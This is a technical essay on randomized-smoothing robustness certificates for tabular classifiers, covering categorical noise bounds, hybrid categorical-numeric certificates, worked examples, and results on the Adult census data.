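Gaussian certificates are poorly suited to categorical features. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies one to records that include yes/no flags. The certified radii are at most 0.15, which is too small to cover flipping a flag, the only change a flag can undergo. The certificate therefore gives no protection against changes to flags, although the paper calls it conservative because an attacker limited to that radius cannot flip one. For one-hot housing columns, changing the category moves the record a distance of 1.41. With σ = 0.5, certifying that distance would require p, the probability that the model predicts the same class for a noisy copy of the record, to be above 0.997. That probability would be estimated from copies whose housing values match no actual category.

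Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) derived the bound for noise that replaces one level with another in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. Suppose a field has four levels and the noise is uniform replacement, so each copy keeps the original level with probability 1 − β and otherwise draws one uniformly from all four. Let p be 0.9, and suppose someone changes the field's level.

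The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the probability of each level around the original record and around the changed one.
2. Rank the levels by the ratio of the first probability to the second.
3. Give the original class to copies in that order until their probability around the original record adds up to 0.9, then add up their probability around the changed record.

| Noise | Level in the copy | Probability around original | Probability around changed | Share given the original class |
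|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8 | original level | 0.40 | 0.20 | all |
| β = 0.8 | the two uninvolved levels | 0.40 | 0.40 | all |
| β = 0.8 | new level | 0.20 | 0.40 | half |
| β = 0.25 | original level | 0.8125 | 0.0625 | all |
| β = 0.25 | the two uninvolved levels | 0.125 | 0.125 | 70% |
| β = 0.25 | new level | 0.0625 | 0.8125 | none |

With heavy noise, the worst-case average is 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.80, so the prediction is certified against any change to this field. With light noise, the worst-case average is 0.0625 + 0.0875 = 0.15, which is too low to certify the prediction.

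Light noise fails because too many copies still depend on the original level. A redrawn level does not depend on the original, so only the 1 − β of copies that are not redrawn can differ. At β = 0.25, that is three quarters of them. A certificate is still possible at this noise level, but p would have to exceed 0.96. If p stayed at 0.9, β would have to exceed 0.5. However, heavier noise usually lowers p because the model has less information. At β = 1 the bound equals p, but only because the smoothed model ignores the field completely.

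The Gaussian case has no step that gives half of a group the original class. Gaussian noise spreads probability smoothly, so the analyst can move the cutoff in the ranking until the total is exactly 0.9. Categorical noise puts probability on separate levels. At β = 0.8, adding the last level raises the total from 0.8 to 1.0, so the only way to reach 0.9 is to split that level. A real model can do this by responding to other noisy features. Choosing levels to reach a fixed total is a fractional knapsack problem, named after the task of packing a bag of fixed capacity with items that can be cut. It is easy to solve by working down the ranking, but there is no simple formula for the radius.

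When several fields change, the analyst ranks combinations of levels. If the fields have the same number of levels and the same β, the ratio depends only on how many changed fields have their original level in the copy and how many have their new one. So r changed fields give only 2r + 1 different ratios, as Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) showed in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*. In the example with β = 0.8 and p = 0.9, the worst-case average is 0.72 after two changes and 0.66 after three.

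### Different noise for ones and zeros

Many tables have many flags that are nearly all 0, such as a record of which of 100 products a customer owns. If the noise flips every flag with probability 0.1, it adds about ten false products to each copy, outnumbering the few the customer owns. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore flip ones and zeros at different rates. A high rate for ones and a low rate for zeros keeps the copies realistic while hiding much of the original information.

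They tested this on a neural network that classifies graph nodes from attributes that are mostly zero. When they flipped both ones and zeros with probability 0.1, the certificates covered an average of 2.03 added or 2.03 deleted entries. When they flipped ones with probability 0.6 and zeros with probability 0.01, the averages rose to 3.38 additions and 9.99 deletions. The larger gain for deletions is expected, since the noise deletes entries so often.

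The version for fields with more than two levels treats one level as the baseline, with one flip rate for leaving it and another for leaving any other level. This suits a field where most customers have the same value, such as "no previous default". The method also allows separate budgets and flip rates for different groups of features, but it soon requires a lot of computation as the number of groups grows.

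### Why separate certificates don't combine

Separate certificates for numeric and categorical changes do not guarantee that a prediction stays the same when both changes happen together. Suppose a record has both the four-level field and numeric features, with β = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. One certificate covers any numeric move shorter than 0.64, and another covers any change of the categorical field. But with a numeric move of 0.62 and a change of category, the worst-case average is 0.47, so some model with p = 0.9 would change its prediction.

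Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, trace this to how the copies are ranked. In a joint attack, the ratio for each copy is the categorical ratio times the numeric one, so a copy whose categorical ratio alone would rank it low can still rank high if its numeric ratio is large enough. The worst model relies on this trade-off, which no pair of separate cutoffs, one for categories and one for numbers, can reproduce.

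The two bounds can be applied in sequence. After the category changes, the average is at least 0.80, and applying the Gaussian formula to 0.80 instead of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.42. This radius is valid but conservative, because it assumes the worst possible model for each change separately, and a single model may not be the worst case for both.

### The hybrid certificate

The theorem of Delattre and colleagues gives the exact worst case for the joint change. Let P_k be the probability of level k around the original record, Q_k its probability around the changed record, and γ_k = Q_k/P_k. (With several categorical fields, k runs over combinations of levels.) The worst model gives the original class to every copy whose joint ratio, changed over original, is at most some cutoff t. The cutoff has to satisfy one equation:

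Σ_k P_k Φ(a_k) = p, where a_k = r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(ln t − ln γ_k)

The worst-case average then follows directly:

V = Σ_k Q_k Φ(a_k − r/σ)

The Gaussian noise makes the equation solvable. Within each level, it spreads the copies over a continuous range of ratios, so the left-hand side rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as t increases. Exactly one t gives the required p, and no group of copies with the same ratio has to be split. The theorem also shows that V never rises as r increases, so the analyst needs to check only the largest numeric move in the budget.

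For the example with one changed field, the radius is 0.58. At that distance t is 2.28, and the terms are:

| Level in the copy | P_k | Given original class, around original | Q_k | Given original class, around changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original level | 0.4 | 97% | 0.2 | 77% |
| the two uninvolved levels | 0.4 | 90% | 0.4 | 55% |
| new level | 0.2 | 76% | 0.4 | 32% |
| Weighted total | | 0.90 | | 0.50 |

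Allowing one category change therefore reduces the numeric radius only from 0.64 to 0.58, whereas the chained bound gives 0.42. With two changed fields of this kind, the radius is 0.52.

The algorithm for a given record and budget is as follows:

1. Draw noisy copies, changing categories and numbers independently, and compute a lower confidence limit for p.
2. List the categorical changes that the budget allows.
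3. For each change, find t by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it.
4. Compute V for each change and keep the smallest.
5. Certify the prediction if that value is above τ.

To find the largest certified radius, the analyst repeats steps 3 to 5 for different values of r. Rounding t down keeps the result safe. Only step 1 runs the model, so the remaining steps take little compute.

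Delattre and colleagues shorten the list in step 2 by noting that, under uniform replacement, only the number of changes matters. That holds for text, where every position has the same vocabulary, but fields in a table have different numbers of levels, which affects the bound. For example, changing one field at β = 0.8 gives a worst-case average of 0.80 with four levels and 0.825 with three. The analyst should therefore check each set of fields, but eight categorical features and two changes give only 28 sets.

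Comparisons of noise levels also depend on how β is defined. The paper's appendix draws the replacement only from the feature's other levels, so β = 0.8 in the four-level example corresponds to β = 0.6 there.

### Results on census data

Delattre and colleagues tested the certificate on the Adult census data with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They standardised the numeric features and one-hot encoded the categorical ones. Certified accuracy is the share of records that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a guarantee. When no category could change, this share stayed above 30% up to a numeric radius of 1.9. With two changed categories, they could not certify any predictions beyond a radius of 0.75.

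The steep fall is probably due partly to light noise. Under the paper's definition, with its default of β = 0.25, certifying against a single change requires p above 0.944 for a four-level field and above 0.995 for a 40-level field.

A certified accuracy of 30% is also low for these data. About three quarters of the people are in the lower income group, so a model that always predicted that group would have a certified accuracy of about 75% for any budget. Delattre and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check, and it shows that the method works on mixed data but not that the certified model would be useful.

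*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier method that gives joint certificates without sampling, but only for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single split. Because each stump uses one feature, the ensemble's output is a sum of separate effects, and the method can calculate its exact distribution under noise added to the numeric features. For categorical features, the method adds no noise. It finds the most damaging change to each one, adds up the largest of these effects, and shifts the distribution by the total.

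On the Adult data, their balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 77.5% with no changes. At a numeric radius of 0.75, the certified balanced accuracy was 63.3% with no changed category, 47.4% with one and 29.3% with two. A constant prediction would score 50%. These figures can't be compared directly with those for the support vector machine because the accuracy measures differ, but both methods lose much of their certified accuracy after two changes.

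### A guarantee for a different model

A smoothing certificate applies to the model's average over noisy copies of the input, which may behave differently from the original model. Consider a home owner whose debt is 1.5 standard deviations below average. Under the lender's original rule, he would still get the loan after moving to other housing if his debt rose by less than 0.875. If the lender smooths the rule with σ = 0.5 and redraws housing uniformly with β = 0.8, the hybrid certificate covers any change of housing together with a rise in debt of up to 1.13.

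The certified radius is larger than the original rule allows because smoothing reduces the effect of housing. If he moved to other housing and his debt rose by 1.1, the smoothed model would approve him but the original would refuse him. A lender can rely on the certificate only if it makes its decisions with the smoothed model, which means using the random copies and accepting any loss of accuracy they cause.

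This lender also does not need the certificate, because the score is a sum of separate effects. The analyst can add the worst housing effect and calculate exactly how much margin remains for debt. The same applies to any linear model, including the support vector machine in the Adult test. Smoothing is worthwhile when the model is too complicated for this calculation.

### Weighting the changes

The uniform certificate counts a change from owner to renter the same as a change from owner to other housing. An analyst can instead assign different costs to different changes. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues to allow different costs for additions and deletions. The analyst then certifies robustness to every mix of changes whose total cost is within the budget. If an addition costs 1 and a deletion costs 3,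 a budget of 6 covers six additions, two deletions, or three additions and one deletion.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), which develops attacks and defences based on costs, notes that the defender must estimate the attacker's costs and budget, and the value of a successful attack. On a loan form, falsely ticking "own" might have a lower cost than understating a debt that the lender can check with a credit bureau.

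The hybrid theorem doesn't require uniform replacement and works with any transition matrix in which every level that can occur around the changed record can also occur around the original. Suppose the noise turns "own" into own, rent and other with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, "rent" into the same three with probabilities 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, and "other" into them with probabilities 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. For an owner with p = 0.9 and no numeric change, the worst-case average is 0.875 after a change to renting and 0.30 after a change to other housing. The prediction is therefore certified against the first change but not the second. This noise suits an analyst who considers a move from owning to renting a small change, but the distances between levels need the same justification as in any distance-weighted rule.

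Numeric features can have unequal budgets too. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses a different noise level for each feature, which extends the certified region further along features with more noise. With p = 0.9 and noise of 0.5 in debt and 0.1 in age, debt alone could change by up to 0.64 and age alone by up to 0.13. A single radius for both features would be limited to 0.13, hiding the larger change certified for debt.

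### Excluding impossible records

A budget defined by distance and number of changes includes records that can't exist, such as a Sunday marked as a working day. The guarantee remains true, but it may be smaller than necessary if only an impossible record could change the prediction. The analyst can leave impossible combinations off the list in step 2. Under uniform replacement this often makes no difference, because any remaining change to the same fields gives the same bound.

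Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that discarding impossible noisy copies and calculating p from the rest can produce false certificates. If a filter discards nine in ten copies and 90% of the survivors get the original class, only 9% of all copies were both kept and given that class. The usual proof applies to the 9% rather than the 90%, because the share of copies that survive can change when the record changes.

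In one of their examples, a filter keeps only values below −1 or above 1, and the model assigns a different class to each side. For a record at −0.1 with σ = 1, the survivors' vote is 57.6% and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. The prediction actually changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues correct the radius by using the shares of all copies, including the discarded ones:

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B))

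s_A is the share of copies that are kept and given the leading class, and s_B is the same share for the runner-up. In the example, this gives exactly 0.1. The ordinary formula is still valid if the kept region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A simple range limit on debt meets this condition. Repairing impossible copies with a fixed rule, instead of discarding them, is also safe because the repair then counts as part of the model. The proofs cover Gaussian noise, but a filter on categories would cause the same problem, since the share of copies it keeps can also depend on the original level.

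For tree models, exact search can enforce constraints without smoothing. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests two tree ensembles that detect network intrusions. The search changes only features that an attacker controls, keeps whole-number features whole, and keeps each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. The search confirmed that the ensembles were robust within those limits, and the guarantee applies to the original models. The paper suggests that many of the trees' splits may use features the attacker can't control, but doesn't verify this. If they do, the result depends heavily on correctly identifying which features the attacker controls. Horváth and colleagues point out that exact search becomes impractical for many larger ensembles.
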